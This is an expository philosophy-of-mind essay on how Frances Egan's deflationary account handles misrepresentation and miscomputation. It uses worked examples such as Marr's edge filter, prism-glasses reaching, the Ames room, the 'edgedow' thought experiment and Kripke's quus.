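# Misrepresentation and error when cognitive content is only an explanatory gloss

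## What misrepresentation is and why a theory of content must allow for it

Misrepresentation, in the philosophy of mind, occurs when a mental state represents the world as being a way that it isn't. For example, someone glancing into a dim hallway might mistake a coat on a hook for a man. Cognitive scientists explain abilities such as seeing and reaching by positing states inside the head that represent things outside it, and those states are sometimes inaccurate. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another, and much of the debate has been about error.

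Computational theories of mind treat the brain as a system that computes mathematical functions. Such a function maps arguments to values, as addition maps 2 and 3 to 5. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that a computational theory of a mechanism needs only this mathematical content, and that describing inner states as representing flies or coffee cups is an informal addition that helps with explanation. *How to think about mental content* (Egan, 2013) discusses a model in which the brain guides the hand to an object by subtracting one vector from another, and notes that a mariner could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure. The subtraction can be correct in both cases even though the hand misses the cup and the mariner finds no treasure. Since a mapping between numbers is not about cups or treasure, it is unclear what the system got wrong if it computed the same function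 as always.

### Vehicles, contents and an adding machine

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state or structure that produces its effects, such as a pattern of firing in a population of neurons or a numeral on a display. The representation's content is how it represents things as being. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* ties content to a satisfaction condition, the condition under which the state represents accurately. If a state has the content *there is a cat here*, its satisfaction condition is that a cat is present. A state misrepresents when its vehicle occurs but its satisfaction condition does not hold. This can happen even when the vehicle arises in the ordinary way in a healthy system.

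Egan's standard illustration is a machine that adds, and it descends from the philosopher Robert Cummins. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, began from an awkward fact: addition relates numbers, and numbers are not states of any physical system. An adding machine has button presses and display states. It adds only because those states stand for numbers under an interpretation. Egan spells this out with two mappings:

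- The *realization function* takes physical states to vehicles. It groups the machine's physical states by the part they play in its working and ignores their other differences, much as molecular biologists group chemical structures into genes by what they do in producing proteins.
- The *interpretation function* takes vehicles to contents, which here are numbers.

Suppose a user enters 2 and 3. The machine goes into two physical states, which realize the vehicles s₁ and s₂, and the interpretation function assigns 2 to s₁ and 3 to s₂. Those states cause a further physical state, which realizes the vehicle s₃, and the interpretation function assigns 5 to s₃. Writing I for the interpretation function, the machine computes addition if, whenever s₁ and s₂ together cause s₃,

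I(s₃) = I(s₁) + I(s₂)

for every pair of numbers in the machine's range. All the causing happens among the physical states. The number 5 pushes nothing.

Cummins adds that this sort of representation consists only in the match between the machine's transitions and the sums. If someone crosses the display wires so that the shape "8" lights up whenever the sum is 5, the machine still adds, and its "8" represents 5, whatever the shape means to the person reading it. We find out what represents what by looking for the mapping under which the transitions are sums. Egan points out that such mappings are easy to find, and most philosophers have required more than such a mapping before accepting that a state represents a cat.

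### Mathematical content, cognitive content and the gloss

Egan calls the argument or value to which a system's state is mapped the state's *mathematical content*. Its *cognitive content* is what it is said to represent in the world, such as the position of a hand. Even the adding machine illustrates the difference. Suppose a grocer uses it to count the oranges in two crates, entering 2 and 3 from the labels, but the second crate holds 4. The display shows 5, which is the correct sum but the wrong number of oranges. Everything inside the machine is the same as it would be if the second crate did hold 3.

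Three more of Egan's terms say where each kind of content belongs.

The *theory proper* is the explanatory part of a computational theory. It specifies the mathematical function the mechanism computes, the algorithms, structures and processes involved, and the relevant facts about the normal environment. Egan holds that, strictly speaking, this is enough to explain why an organism succeeds at a task and why it occasionally fails.

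The *ecological component* is the part of the theory proper that deals with the environment. It typically states which distal conditions (those in the world rather than at the sense organs) reliably correlate with which internal states in normal circumstances. These facts explain why computing this mathematical function helps a creature see or reach in this environment. They also limit which cognitive contents a theorist can reasonably assign, though they leave more than one possible.

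The *intentional gloss* is the informal description of internal states as representing things in the world. "Intentional" here refers to aboutness, not to intending. Theorists add the gloss to connect the mathematics with the ability they set out to explain, which they first described in terms of seeing or knowing. Cognitive content and error about the world both belong to the gloss. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of a 2025 book, Egan describes the gloss as sorting purely causal processes into accurate runs, in which a state's normal stimulus causes it, and mistakes, in which something else does.

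Egan's view of mathematical content seems to have loosened. In 2013 Egan wrote that the structures in a computational theory have their mathematical contents essentially, so that a structure with a different mathematical content would be a different type of structure. In the later summary, Egan treats no representational content as essential to a mental state, and sees little point in asking whether a structure *really* represents a particular vector, since that description follows from treating the mechanism as computing vector subtraction. The change matters little for error about the world, because both versions include the computed mathematical function in the theory proper and exclude cognitive content.

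### Why error became the test of representation

Many things carry information but cannot misrepresent. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, for example, and smoke about fire. Philosophers, following Paul Grice, call this natural meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the spots on a patient named Colleen with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles". If the spots naturally mean measles, then Colleen has measles. If an allergy produced them, they never meant measles, and any mistake was the doctor's. The sentence means the same thing whether or not Colleen has measles, so it can be false, and thoughts are like the sentence in this respect.

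Fred Dretske, who built a theory of mind on information, ran into this difficulty. His basic notion was indication. One state of affairs indicates another only if the second obtains, and is certain to obtain given the first and suitable background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) concludes that "misindication" is impossible. Representation must therefore be something more than indication. In a 1988 passage that Egan quotes, Dretske distinguishes the two by the power to misrepresent. He holds that only a system that can get things wrong has, "in its power to get things right, something approximating meaning".

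A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. A state that was true in any weather would have some other content, or none. Any representation with a satisfaction condition that the world may fail to meet can therefore be in error, however simple it is. A creature that happens never to err can still represent, because the requirement is only that error be possible. The requirement also has exceptions, and the encyclopedia entry applies it only to "most kinds" of representational state. The belief that 2 and 3 make 5 cannot be false, yet it surely has content. But the requirement is hard to resist for states about things like cats and cups, since these states can always fail to match the world.

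### The cat and the rat

The simplest attempt to explain content in natural terms is to say that a state means whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory. In Egan's example, cats usually cause an internal state S, but on a dark night a large rat causes it. We want to say that the creature has misrepresented the rat as a cat. But if S means whatever causes it, its content is *cat or large rat on a dark night*, and S is accurate. The theory rules out every other error in the same way, because anything that causes S is included in its content. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

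Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter of the same 1989 work, gives two reasons why it does not help to dismiss the rat as a freak cause and count only reliable causes. First, if one describes the night in enough detail, the rat becomes a reliable cause, since that rat at that distance in that light would produce S every time. Second, some mistakes are regular. A person who always takes shrews for mice is making an error, but on a theory of reliable causes that person has an accurate state about mice or shrews.

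Counting only what causes S in good conditions, such as daylight at close range, does better at excluding rats from what S means. It still leaves too many candidates, because even in daylight a cat causes S through a chain of intermediaries that includes a cat-like pattern on the retina. The rat on the dark night also produces such a pattern, so S is accurate in that case if it means *cat-like pattern on the retina* and mistaken if it means *cat*. Examining the event more closely will not settle which it means.

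This is why Egan says that the connection between determinate content and error is "constitutive". A state can be wrong only if it has a determinate satisfaction condition that isn't met. The encyclopedia entry on teleological theories likewise says that explaining how a state gets its content is not a separate task from explaining how it can be wrong. Error probably doesn't require complete determinacy, though. If S could mean only *cat* or *domestic cat*, the rat would satisfy neither, and S would be wrong on either reading. But S can't be wrong if the rat satisfies a candidate content that nothing excludes, and the causal theory supplies several such candidates.

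Trying to fix one half of the problem can also make the other half worse. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds this in Dretske's work. If a state must correlate perfectly with its object while the animal is learning, its content is determinate, but the animal cannot make mistakes during learning, as real animals constantly do. If the correlation may be looser, mistakes are possible, but the state then correlates to some degree with many things. In a bird that catches flies, these might include flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and the correlations alone don't determine which of them is the content.

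### Two senses of "function"

Much of the dispute over error depends on the meaning of "function", a word the two main parties use differently. In computational theories it means a mathematical function, a mapping from arguments to values. In biology and engineering it usually means a teleological function, which is what a part or system is *for*, as fixed by selection, learning or design. The teleological function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but fails to perform it.

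A car's fuel gauge, an example Cummins uses in explaining Dretske, has a function in both the mathematical and the teleological sense. It maps the level of liquid in the tank to a needle position, which is a mathematical function. Its teleological function is to indicate how much fuel is left. If someone fills the tank with water, the needle goes to "full". The mapping is unchanged, but the gauge has failed to perform its teleological function. On Dretske's view, this failure makes the reading a misrepresentation.

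A mathematical function supplies no such standard, because it only pairs arguments with values and has no purpose. A device that pairs them differently computes a different mathematical function, unless something else determines which one it was supposed to compute. Egan accepts that evolution shapes cognitive mechanisms and that a mechanism may be an adaptation, but denies that its evolutionary history determines what its states represent. So the standard that makes the gauge's reading, or the creature's cat-state, *wrong* has to come from somewhere else.

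Philosophers have looked for that standard in three places. Egan finds it in the cognitive task that a theorist sets out to explain, and combines this with a position that Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe as realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content. Realists about content want a standard that doesn't depend on who is explaining, and many look for it in causes, history or teleological function. One tenet of realism, according to Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, is that content does not simply derive from people's own interpretive activities. A third group places error wholly in the descriptions people give. It includes fictionalists, who treat talk of representation as a useful fiction, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thinks that notions like "error" have no serious place in a science of the mind. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's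 Deflating Mental Representation*, presents Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, though it can look close to the views of this third group.

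## Egan's account: the usual computation, in conditions where it fails the task

Many perceptual mistakes happen while the visual or other perceptual system is working normally. Someone on a dim staircase may take a shadow for the edge of a step, although their visual system is processing the light just as it would at noon. Egan's account of error centers on such cases. Egan writes that assigning cognitive content allows for misrepresentation, "but only relative to a particular cognitive task or ...". The task the theorist set out to explain supplies a standard of correctness, which a mathematical function lacks. In cases of error, the system does its usual mathematical work, but conditions are unusual and the work doesn't accomplish that task.

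### Marr's filter and a row of six numbers

Egan's main example is a filter that operates early in visual processing, from the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 theory. Its input is an array of light intensities, one for each point of the retinal image, and its output shows where the intensity changes sharply. The filter can be described informally in many ways, but Egan stresses that for Marr the important description is the mathematical one, that it computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

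The Laplacian measures how the slope of the intensity changes from point to point. Along a single row, one can approximate it with the second difference, which for a point x with intensity I(x) is

I(x−1) − 2I(x) + I(x+1)

Take the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, which is dark on the left and bright on the right. The end points each lack a neighbour, so there are four points to work out:

- second point: 10 − 20 + 10 = 0
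- third point: 10 − 20 + 50 = 40
- fourth point: 10 − 100 + 50 = −40
- fifth point: 50 − 100 + 50 = 0

The output changes from positive to negative between the third and fourth points. This is a zero-crossing, and Marr and Ellen Hildreth's 1980 model of edge detection uses zero-crossings because they mark sharp changes of intensity.

The Gaussian part of the filter reduces noise. Suppose the recorded intensity of a plain wall should be 10 everywhere, but noise raises it to 14 at one point. The second differences around that point are 4, −8 and 4, so the output has two zero-crossings where the wall has no edge. Smoothing replaces each intensity with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with the nearest points counting most. With a weight of one half for the point and one quarter for each neighbour, the 14 becomes 12, and the bump is half as high. The step from 10 to 50 still rises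 by the full 40 after smoothing, but more gradually, and its zero-crossing stays in the same place. Heavier smoothing flattens the bump further, so a sharp change that shows up at several scales of smoothing is unlikely to be noise.

Suppose the six numbers come one evening from a dark cup in front of a pale wall, with three points on the cup and three on the wall. The next evening the cup is gone, but a shadow falls across the wall, so the three shaded points measure 10 and the three lit points measure 50. The row is the same, so the filter's output is too. The output is also correct on both evenings, since the second differences of these numbers are 0, 40, −40, 0.

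To explain how people see where things are, a theorist will gloss the zero-crossing as representing an edge, meaning an object's boundary. This gloss makes the state accurate on the first evening and mistaken on the second; otherwise, the two evenings differ only in what was in front of the eye.

Egan's example depends on a narrow sense of "edge" that excludes the borders of shadows. In Marr's theory, a sharp change that persists across scales usually corresponds to a physical change in the scene, which may be in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. The border of a shadow is a change in illumination, so if "edge" covered all of these, there would be no mistake. The narrow sense is the natural one if the task is to find the cup.

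### Four places in the account

Egan doesn't write the account as a formula, but it involves four things that can vary separately.

| Place | In the shadow case | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function computed | Laplacian of a Gaussian | Theory proper |
| Conditions | A strong shadow in dim light | The theory proper describes normal conditions; the present ones are facts about the occasion |
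| Task | Seeing where things are | The everyday description of the ability, from which the theorist starts |
| Assigned content | *Edge*, meaning an object's boundary | Intentional gloss |

On this account, a state misrepresents when (a) the system computes its usual mathematical function, (b) doing so doesn't accomplish the task in the conditions at hand, and (c) the content that theorists assign to the state doesn't hold. Together, (a) and (b) might be called a *failure of fit*. Neither involves content, so someone could establish that a filter suits daylight and fails in deep shadow without any view about what its states represent.

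In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan holds that the theory proper accounts for failure as well as success, and it seems to do so in the shadow case. The filter produces a zero-crossing wherever the intensity steps up or down. In ordinary conditions, steps that persist across scales usually come from physical boundaries in the scene, many of them the boundaries of objects. In this case, the step came from a shadow. Together, these facts are enough to explain why the person looked for an object that wasn't there.

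The assigned content depends partly on the theorist's purposes, but the theorist can't choose it freely. Egan's example is interpreting a system's states as representing share prices. This would be justified only if the states tracked the market, which almost certainly requires a causal connection to it. The system must also use the states in a way that serves the task. So a theorist can't show that Marr's filter is constantly in error just by declaring that its outputs represent share prices.

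Within those limits, changing a state's content can remove the misrepresentation without removing the failure of fit. Egan notes that when a structure has too many different causes in the world, theorists may assign it a proximal content, saying for example that zero-crossings represent discontinuities in the image. The image did contain a discontinuity on the evening of the shadow, so the state is accurate with this content, but the person is no better at finding the cup. If anything misrepresents in this case, it is some later state that theorists gloss as being about objects.

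### Why the theory starts from success

In a set of lecture slides, Egan (2018) points out that calling a class of behaviour a capacity isn't neutral, because it presumes that the behaviour is successful. Vision scientists start from the fact that people can mostly see where things are, and then try to explain how they do it.

In Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's model of reaching, described in the previous section, the brain performs three computations. It works out where the hand is from the angles of the joints and signals from the muscles. It subtracts this from the position of the target, which it gets from the retina and the orientation of the eyes and head. Then it converts the difference into changes in joint angle.

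Suppose a person's hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 20), measured in centimetres. The difference is (20, 15), and a movement of that size brings the hand to the cup. Now suppose the person puts on prism glasses that shift the cup's visible position 5 centimetres to the right. The person sees the cup at (35, 20) and the computed difference is (25, 15), so on the first attempt the hand lands 5 centimetres to the right of the cup. The subtraction is still correct, and it would count as a success if we had asked only how brains subtract vectors. The reach counts as a failure because we described the ability as getting hold of the cup.

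Starting from success also removes an apparent circularity. Egan holds that one must settle a state's content before sorting its occurrences into accurate ones and mistakes, but also that scientists look at "characteristic patterns of error" when they assign content. This would be circular if those errors were false representations, but scientists can observe failures at a task before assigning any content. For example, one can see that an ant has missed its nest without having any opinion on what its neurons represent. The psychologist Randy Gallistel credited the Tunisian desert ant with an internal representation of its position in coordinates after studying where foraging ants succeed and fail.

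A reader of Egan's precis objected that this starting point undermines the division between theory and gloss, because if the theorist begins with an ability such as catching prey or knowing where the cup is, interpretation affects from the start which mechanisms and correlations the theorist looks for. Egan replied that the ability to be explained is described in intentional terms, but the explanation need not be. This seems right as far as it goes, since a chemist can start by asking why a wine tastes sour and finish with an account of its acids that never mentions taste.

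But the reply still takes the standard of correctness from the description of the ability, so an error is only as independent of us as that description is. Egan more or less accepts this, and thinks biology is in the same position. From the viewpoint of fundamental physics, the line between living and non-living matter is at least as arbitrary as the line between a rational process and a mistake, yet nobody concludes that biologists should stop studying life.

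### The Ames room

An Ames room looks rectangular from one particular spot, although its far wall slants so that one corner is much farther from the viewer than the other. A person standing in the near corner looks like a giant. The light that reaches the viewing spot is much like the light from a rectangular room, and the visual system performs its usual computation, so the viewer misjudges the space.

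Unlike the error in the shadow case, this one is systematic and recurs whenever someone looks from that spot. Egan can still count it as an error because she ties content to the task in the *normal* environment, so a visitor's states represent ordinary walls and corners even when the trick room reliably produces them. A theory that ties content to reliable causes could not count it as an error.

Egan then imagines that a room like this is the subject's normal environment. If using these inner structures did nothing to help the subject see what is where, theorists might assign them no cognitive content, though their mathematical content would stay the same. So although a visitor misperceives the room, a permanent resident with the same filter and in the same light would be neither right nor wrong about the walls, because its states wouldn't be about walls.

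Egan's position has some merit, though it is hard to accept at first because a creature that walks into walls all day seems like a clear case of getting things wrong. If the resident never succeeds at finding its way around by sight, there is no ability for a theorist to explain, and little reason to say that its states are about walls rather than about nothing. Similarly, if a sheet of squiggles misled everyone who tried to follow it, wherever they were, we would eventually stop calling it a bad map and doubt that it was a map at all.

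Egan's "might" also matters, because the resident could learn to use the same states to get around. Theorists would then have a success to explain, and they could assign contents suited to the room. The resident could be wrong relative to those contents.

The harder case is someone who moves into the room for good. They are presumably mistaken on the first day, but Egan gives no rule for when the room becomes their normal environment, and so none for when they stop counting as mistaken. This may be no worse than the vagueness of "normal" in other sciences. But a theorist who thinks that error is a plain fact about the newcomer will want something firmer, such as the history of the visual system, to settle whether the newcomer is mistaken.

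### Visua, Twin Visua and the edgedow

In the Ames room, the environment is different and the mechanism fails at its task. In another of Egan's thought experiments, adapted from one by the philosopher Gabriel Segal, the mechanism still succeeds but tracks something different.

Visua is a mechanism that computes the depth of nearby surfaces from disparity, the small differences in where points fall in the two eyes' images. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects, and theorists say it represents edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on another planet, Twin Earth, where light behaves differently. Its states vary with shadows rather than edges, and tracking shadows there helps an organism see what is where. Both mechanisms serve vision, and they compute the same mathematical functions with the same algorithms and neural hardware.

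Egan then imagines that the theorist who described Visua has written a successful textbook, and that an editor wants an edition that will sell on both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" will do for both, so the theorist invents a property, the *edgedow*, that includes edges and shadows. The new edition sells badly, and it needs an appendix for each planet to explain how edgedows relate to the things its readers wanted to know about. Egan concludes that a gloss about distant objects exists to serve a local audience. *Edgedow* is as naturalistically respectable as *edge*, just less convenient. It wouldn't cover every environment either, since the same mechanism could track something else again on a Triplet Earth. A cognitive science written for all possible environments would probably contain nothing that resembled ordinary content.

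Egan tells the story to make a point about content, but it has a direct consequence for error.

| Assigned content | An object's edge causes the state | A shadow causes the state |
|---|---|---|
| *Edge* | Accurate | Mistake |
| *Shadow* | Mistake | Accurate |
| *Edgedow* | Accurate | Accurate |

The contents *edge* and *edgedow* are both available on Earth, but *shadow* isn't, because Visua doesn't track shadows there. So when a shadow sets off Visua one evening on Earth, the state counts as a mistake under the first edition of the textbook, which uses *edge*, and as accurate under the second, which uses *edgedow*. The mechanism, the planet and the shadow are the same in both cases. Error is still possible under the new gloss, since pressing on the eyeballs might put Visua into the state with neither an edge nor a shadow in view.

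The failure of fit is the same whichever edition is used, and the organism still fails to see what is where. A good appendix would tell readers on Earth that edgedows there are normally edges and that this one wasn't. Egan can take this as support, since everything needed to explain the failure stayed the same when the gloss changed. A realist about content will draw the opposite conclusion, that whether an animal has got something wrong can't depend on which readers a book is written for.

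Orlandi's review of the 2025 book disputes the step from this sort of case to deflationism. Orlandi argues that a state can have a genuine meaning in one system even if it could have meant something else in another. An aneroid barometer, for example, can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. By this reasoning, Visua really represents edges and Twin Visua really represents shadows. The objection works against the twin case on its own, because that case shows only that the mechanism doesn't fix the content by itself. The edgedow is harder to dismiss because it is a second acceptable content for the same mechanism, in the same environment and with the same use. A realist therefore has to say why *edge* is the correct content.

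In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Symposium* about the book, Egan states the general claim without a science-fiction example: mental states might have had different contents had the pragmatic considerations behind the attributions been different. The *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) quotes a passage in which Egan supports this with a comparison to measurement. Different contents can pick out the same inner cause of behaviour in physical twins, she says, much as 212 and 100 pick out the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. The review objects that 212 and 100 denote one property, while the twins' thoughts concern different substances. This objection seems to misread the comparison, in which the contents correspond to the numbers and the inner state to the temperature.

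A better reason to be dissatisfied with the comparison is that converting a reading from Fahrenheit to Celsius never makes a correct reading incorrect, whereas replacing *edgedow* with *edge* can make a correct state incorrect. The comparison helps to show that a content can identify a state without being essential to it, but it doesn't show that the choice of content has no effect on whether the state is wrong.

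### Sorting runs into accurate ones and mistakes

In the 2026 precis, Egan separates accurate runs from mistakes by their causes, according to whether a structure's normal stimulus set it off.

Suppose Marr's filter leads to the state that theorists gloss as *edge* on a hundred occasions. Object boundaries cause the state ninety-four times, and shadows cause it six times. Theorists can use the theory proper to give a full causal explanation of every run. When they apply the gloss, they also count ninety-four of the states as accurate and six as mistakes.

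The theory proper cannot sort the hundred occasions into correct and mistaken ones by itself. Its ecological component specifies what the states correlate with in normal conditions, but they correlate with a sharp change of intensity on the retina as well as with the object's boundary. The retinal change was present on all one hundred occasions, so if it is the normal stimulus, there were no mistakes. Someone has to pick the object's boundary from the causal chain, and that choice is made in the gloss.

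The causal wording in the precis doesn't quite match what Egan says elsewhere. In the 2020 paper, Egan says that a system misrepresents if it goes into a state with the content *fly* when no fly is present, whatever caused the state. The two accounts usually agree, but they give different verdicts in lucky cases. Suppose a white cup stands against a white wall with no visible contrast, and a shadow happens to fall exactly along the side of the cup. The shadow causes the edge-state, and there is an edge there. According to the precis, this run is a mistake because the cause is abnormal. According to the 2020 paper, it is accurate, and the person has even succeeded in locating the cup. The 2020 version seems preferable, because an odd cause is a good reason to deny that someone *knows* where the cup is, but it doesn't make them wrong about it.

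It is also unclear whether scientists do much sorting of this kind. The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed around 800 neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and others, using short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responds to a stimulus such as a face. In Middlebrooks's podcast *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025), Machery reports that the neuroscientists were extremely unwilling to say that the brain misrepresents. If activity that normally goes with faces occurs when someone sees a house, they don't say that the brain is misrepresenting the house as a face.

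This fits Egan's claim that the theory proper doesn't need the notion of error. It fits less well with the claim that the gloss is often used to mark mistakes, at least if the gloss is meant to describe how neuroscientists talk. Egan could answer that marking mistakes matters most to people who ask about abilities such as seeing, and less to someone recording from a patch of cortex.

### What the account gains, and what it assumes

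The main attraction of Egan's account is that it allows for error without first finding a natural relation that fixes content. The theorist's purposes settle the content, and misrepresentation then follows immediately, as in the case of the absent fly. Those purposes affect only the gloss, not the science itself. Egan writes in the 2025 book, in a line that Mace and Roskies quote, that a computational theory that uses pragmatic content "incurs no explanatory debt that needs to be discharged".

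The book allows that science finds something like representation in the head. In a passage that appears in Chirimuuta's *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Egan says that computational theories describe a way in which a creature's activity is directed at parts of its surroundings. This directedness is causal and has no correctness conditions. A suitable gloss adds those conditions, and with them "full-blooded representation".

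Chirimuuta is sympathetic to much of this but objects to the inference that correctness is less real than causation. If scientific explanations may mention only causes, that rule already excludes error, so its absence from them isn't a discovery. The objection leaves Egan's account of how error arises intact, but it means that the division between theory and gloss can't by itself show that errors are less real than the processes behind them.

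A further advantage is that the theory holds in any environment. Egan points out that Marr's filter would still compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian in a world where light behaved differently, in a brain in a vat, or as part of a system for hearing. So the theory predicts what the filter will do whether or not the filter is useful there. This especially helps to explain error. Given only the intensities, the theory predicts a zero-crossing at the border of a shadow, but the same output would be an exception to a theory that described the filter simply as an edge detector.

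The environment still matters to the explanation. The philosopher Mohan Matthen accused Egan of ignoring it. Egan (2014) replied in *Explaining representation* that computing this mathematical function would help an organism to see only in some environments, so the theory has to include the facts that make the computation useful. Matthen also doubted that a network of neurons, being so noisy, computes a precise mathematical function at all. Egan replied that hand calculators are noisy too, and that every physical system computes only under idealization. If no neural structure could compute the function even under idealization, the model would be wrong.

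All this assumes that one can say which mathematical function a system computes without deciding what its states represent. Shagrir doubts this in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. Take an electrical gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is high if either input is high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir connects such a gate to sensors that control an arm, and argues that OR explains the movement in one arrangement and AND explains it in another. On Shagrir's view, which function the gate computes depends on what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left or right side of the arm's grasping surface. If so, the first place in Egan's account depends on the fourth, and the mathematics is also partly a gloss.

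Mace and Roskies raise the related worry that experimenters find vehicles by looking for neural signals that correlate with what they already take to be the content, and revise their views of the vehicle and the content together. Egan regards content at that stage as a placeholder that guides the search and is later discarded.

Neither worry much affects the shadow case. The account requires the filter to go through the same causal process on both evenings, and it does, whatever we call the mathematical function. If we read the filter's positive outputs as negative and its negative outputs as positive, the zero-crossing would still be in the middle of the row. The worries are more serious when a mechanism breaks down, because we then have to say which mathematical function it was supposed to compute.

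## Miscomputation: when a system gets its mathematical function wrong

In the shadow and prism-glasses cases, the brain's arithmetic was correct and the person still made a mistake. Egan also allows for errors in the arithmetic itself. Egan (2017) observes in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* that too much alcohol can stop the brain's mechanisms from computing their usual mathematical functions. If a drinker's hand overshoots a cup because the motor system "miscalculated the difference vector", Egan considers that a perfectly good explanation.

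Philosophers call it a miscomputation when a system departs from the mathematical function it is supposed to compute. The difficulty is saying what determines which function that is.

### The same overshoot from two causes

Suppose a person's hand is at (10, 10) and a cup is at (30, 40), in centimetres. The correct difference is (20, 30).

Now suppose alcohol disrupts the subtraction. The system has the right positions for the hand and the cup, but it goes into the state that stands for (25, 30), and the hand lands 5 centimetres too far to the right. The next day the person is sober but wears prism glasses, which make the cup appear at (35, 40). The subtraction is correct, but it again gives (25, 30), and the hand lands in the same wrong place.

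| Reach | Cup's position as seen | Computed difference | Is the subtraction correct? | Where the hand lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (30, 40) | (20, 30) | Yes | (30, 40), on the cup |
| Faulty subtraction | (30, 40) | (25, 30) | No | (35, 40) |
| Prism glasses | (35, 40) | (25, 30) | Yes | (35, 40) |
| Prism glasses, and a subtraction that comes out 5 too small | (35, 40) | (20, 30) | No | (30, 40), on the cup |

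In the last reach, two errors cancel and the person gets the cup, so a miscomputation doesn't guarantee failure at the task. The hand can also miss when the eyes work properly and the arithmetic is correct. Egan mentions a spasm in the arm muscles, which would be a different kind of malfunction.

A vector is neither true nor false by itself, so the state in the drinker's system that stands for (25, 30) is wrong only as the answer to a particular subtraction. In a footnote, Egan writes of a mechanism that "miscalculates (or misrepresents)" the vector from hand to cup, as if these were the same. But the prism wearer's system calculates perfectly and also misrepresents that vector, which is still (20, 30). Only the drinker's system gets the value of its mathematical function wrong. Both systems are wrong about the cup if a theorist glosses their output as the distance and direction to it.

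### Plus, quus and a subtraction that is always 5 out

If some of an adding machine's transitions don't match the sums, it seems to follow that the machine is computing a different mathematical function, one that its transitions do match. For example, suppose an injury leaves someone with a mechanism that always makes the horizontal difference 5 too large. The injured mechanism correctly computes the function "subtract, then add (5, 0)".

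Saul Kripke made this sort of problem famous in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He defined an operation called *quus*, which gives the same result as *plus* when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose someone has only ever worked with numbers below 57, so that all their past answers fit both operations. If they now answer that 68 and 57 make 125, they are right if they were adding all along and wrong if they were "quadding", and we can't tell which from their past answers. Kripke thought that the same problem arises for machines. A real machine is finite and can break down, so its physical behaviour alone doesn't determine whether it is a faulty adder or a working device that computes an unusual function.

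A temporary fault is harder to redescribe in this way than a lasting one. If the same two positions lead to (20, 30) on Thursday and (25, 30) on Friday night, no mathematical function of those positions alone fits both results. The function would have to include another input, such as blood alcohol level. This is mathematically possible, but a theorist who wants to know how people pick up cups has no reason to do it.

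### Egan's answer: a competence that the system sometimes fails to exercise

Egan holds that theories of cognition must explain abilities as well as behaviour, and that they do so by attributing a further, mathematical ability to the system. Crediting a mechanism with the ability to subtract vectors allows for a difference between subtracting them correctly and making a mistake.

Saying that a pocket calculator adds involves some idealization. Addition covers infinitely many numbers, but the calculator can handle only those that fit on its display, and it may give wrong answers if it overheats. Egan still holds that it literally adds. If someone drops it in water, it may go into the states that stand for 2 and 3 and then fail to go into the state that stands for 5.

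Egan adds that we can't call a physical transition a mistake just by describing it. We can judge whether it is correct once we map the physical states to the arguments and values of a mathematical function.

However, the mapping alone can't set the standard for correct computation. We can also map the reaching system's states to the arguments and values of "subtract, then add (5, 0)", which makes the drinker's reach correct and all the sober ones mistaken. But this mapping doesn't fit the ability that the theorist set out to explain. People usually get hold of cups, and subtraction explains how, whereas a system that normally added (5, 0) would normally miss. So Egan bases both the standard for arithmetic and the standard for errors about the world on success at a task in normal conditions.

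This gives a sensible result when a system changes for the better. People who keep reaching through prism glasses soon learn to hit the target. Suppose the change is in the subtraction, so that the positions (35, 40) and (10, 10) now lead to (20, 30). This is wrong as subtraction, but it explains why the person gets the cup. Egan would presumably say that the mechanism has gained a new competence, rather than that it miscalculates on every accurate reach.

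The account has more trouble with someone born with the 5-centimetre shift who has never reached accurately. There is no success to explain, so nothing in this person's own behaviour suggests that the mechanism is supposed to subtract. One could appeal to how other people's brains work, but would then need a reason to judge this brain by their standard.

### What a mechanism is for, and what it actually computes

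Teleological function offers such a reason. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines a physical computer as a mechanism whose teleological function is to compute. Tucker (2018) explains in *How to Explain Miscomputation* that, on this view, a part has a teleological function if it makes a stable contribution to a goal. For organisms the goal is roughly survival, and for artefacts it is a designer's or user's goal. The person with the lifelong shift could therefore have a mechanism *for* subtracting that has never subtracted.

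Artefacts may be subject to several standards at once. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) lists five that Piccinini recognizes: a machine can go wrong relative to its designer's intentions, its blueprint or what the manufacturer built, or because of bad programming or incorrect use. If a factory follows a mistaken blueprint exactly, its calculators are faulty relative to the designer's intentions but not relative to the blueprint.

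Tucker thinks Piccinini has explained how a computer can malfunction but not how it can miscompute. Miscomputing is a way of computing, just as misbehaving is a way of behaving. A calculator whose battery dies has stopped computing, so it isn't miscomputing.

Tucker imagines three devices of the same kind, each of which should output 5 volts or less when both inputs are in that range. One does so, another outputs 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it outputs nothing. All three have the same teleological function, but the second seems to be computing the wrong thing and the third isn't computing at all. To tell them apart, we need an account of what a broken device actually computes as well as what it should compute.

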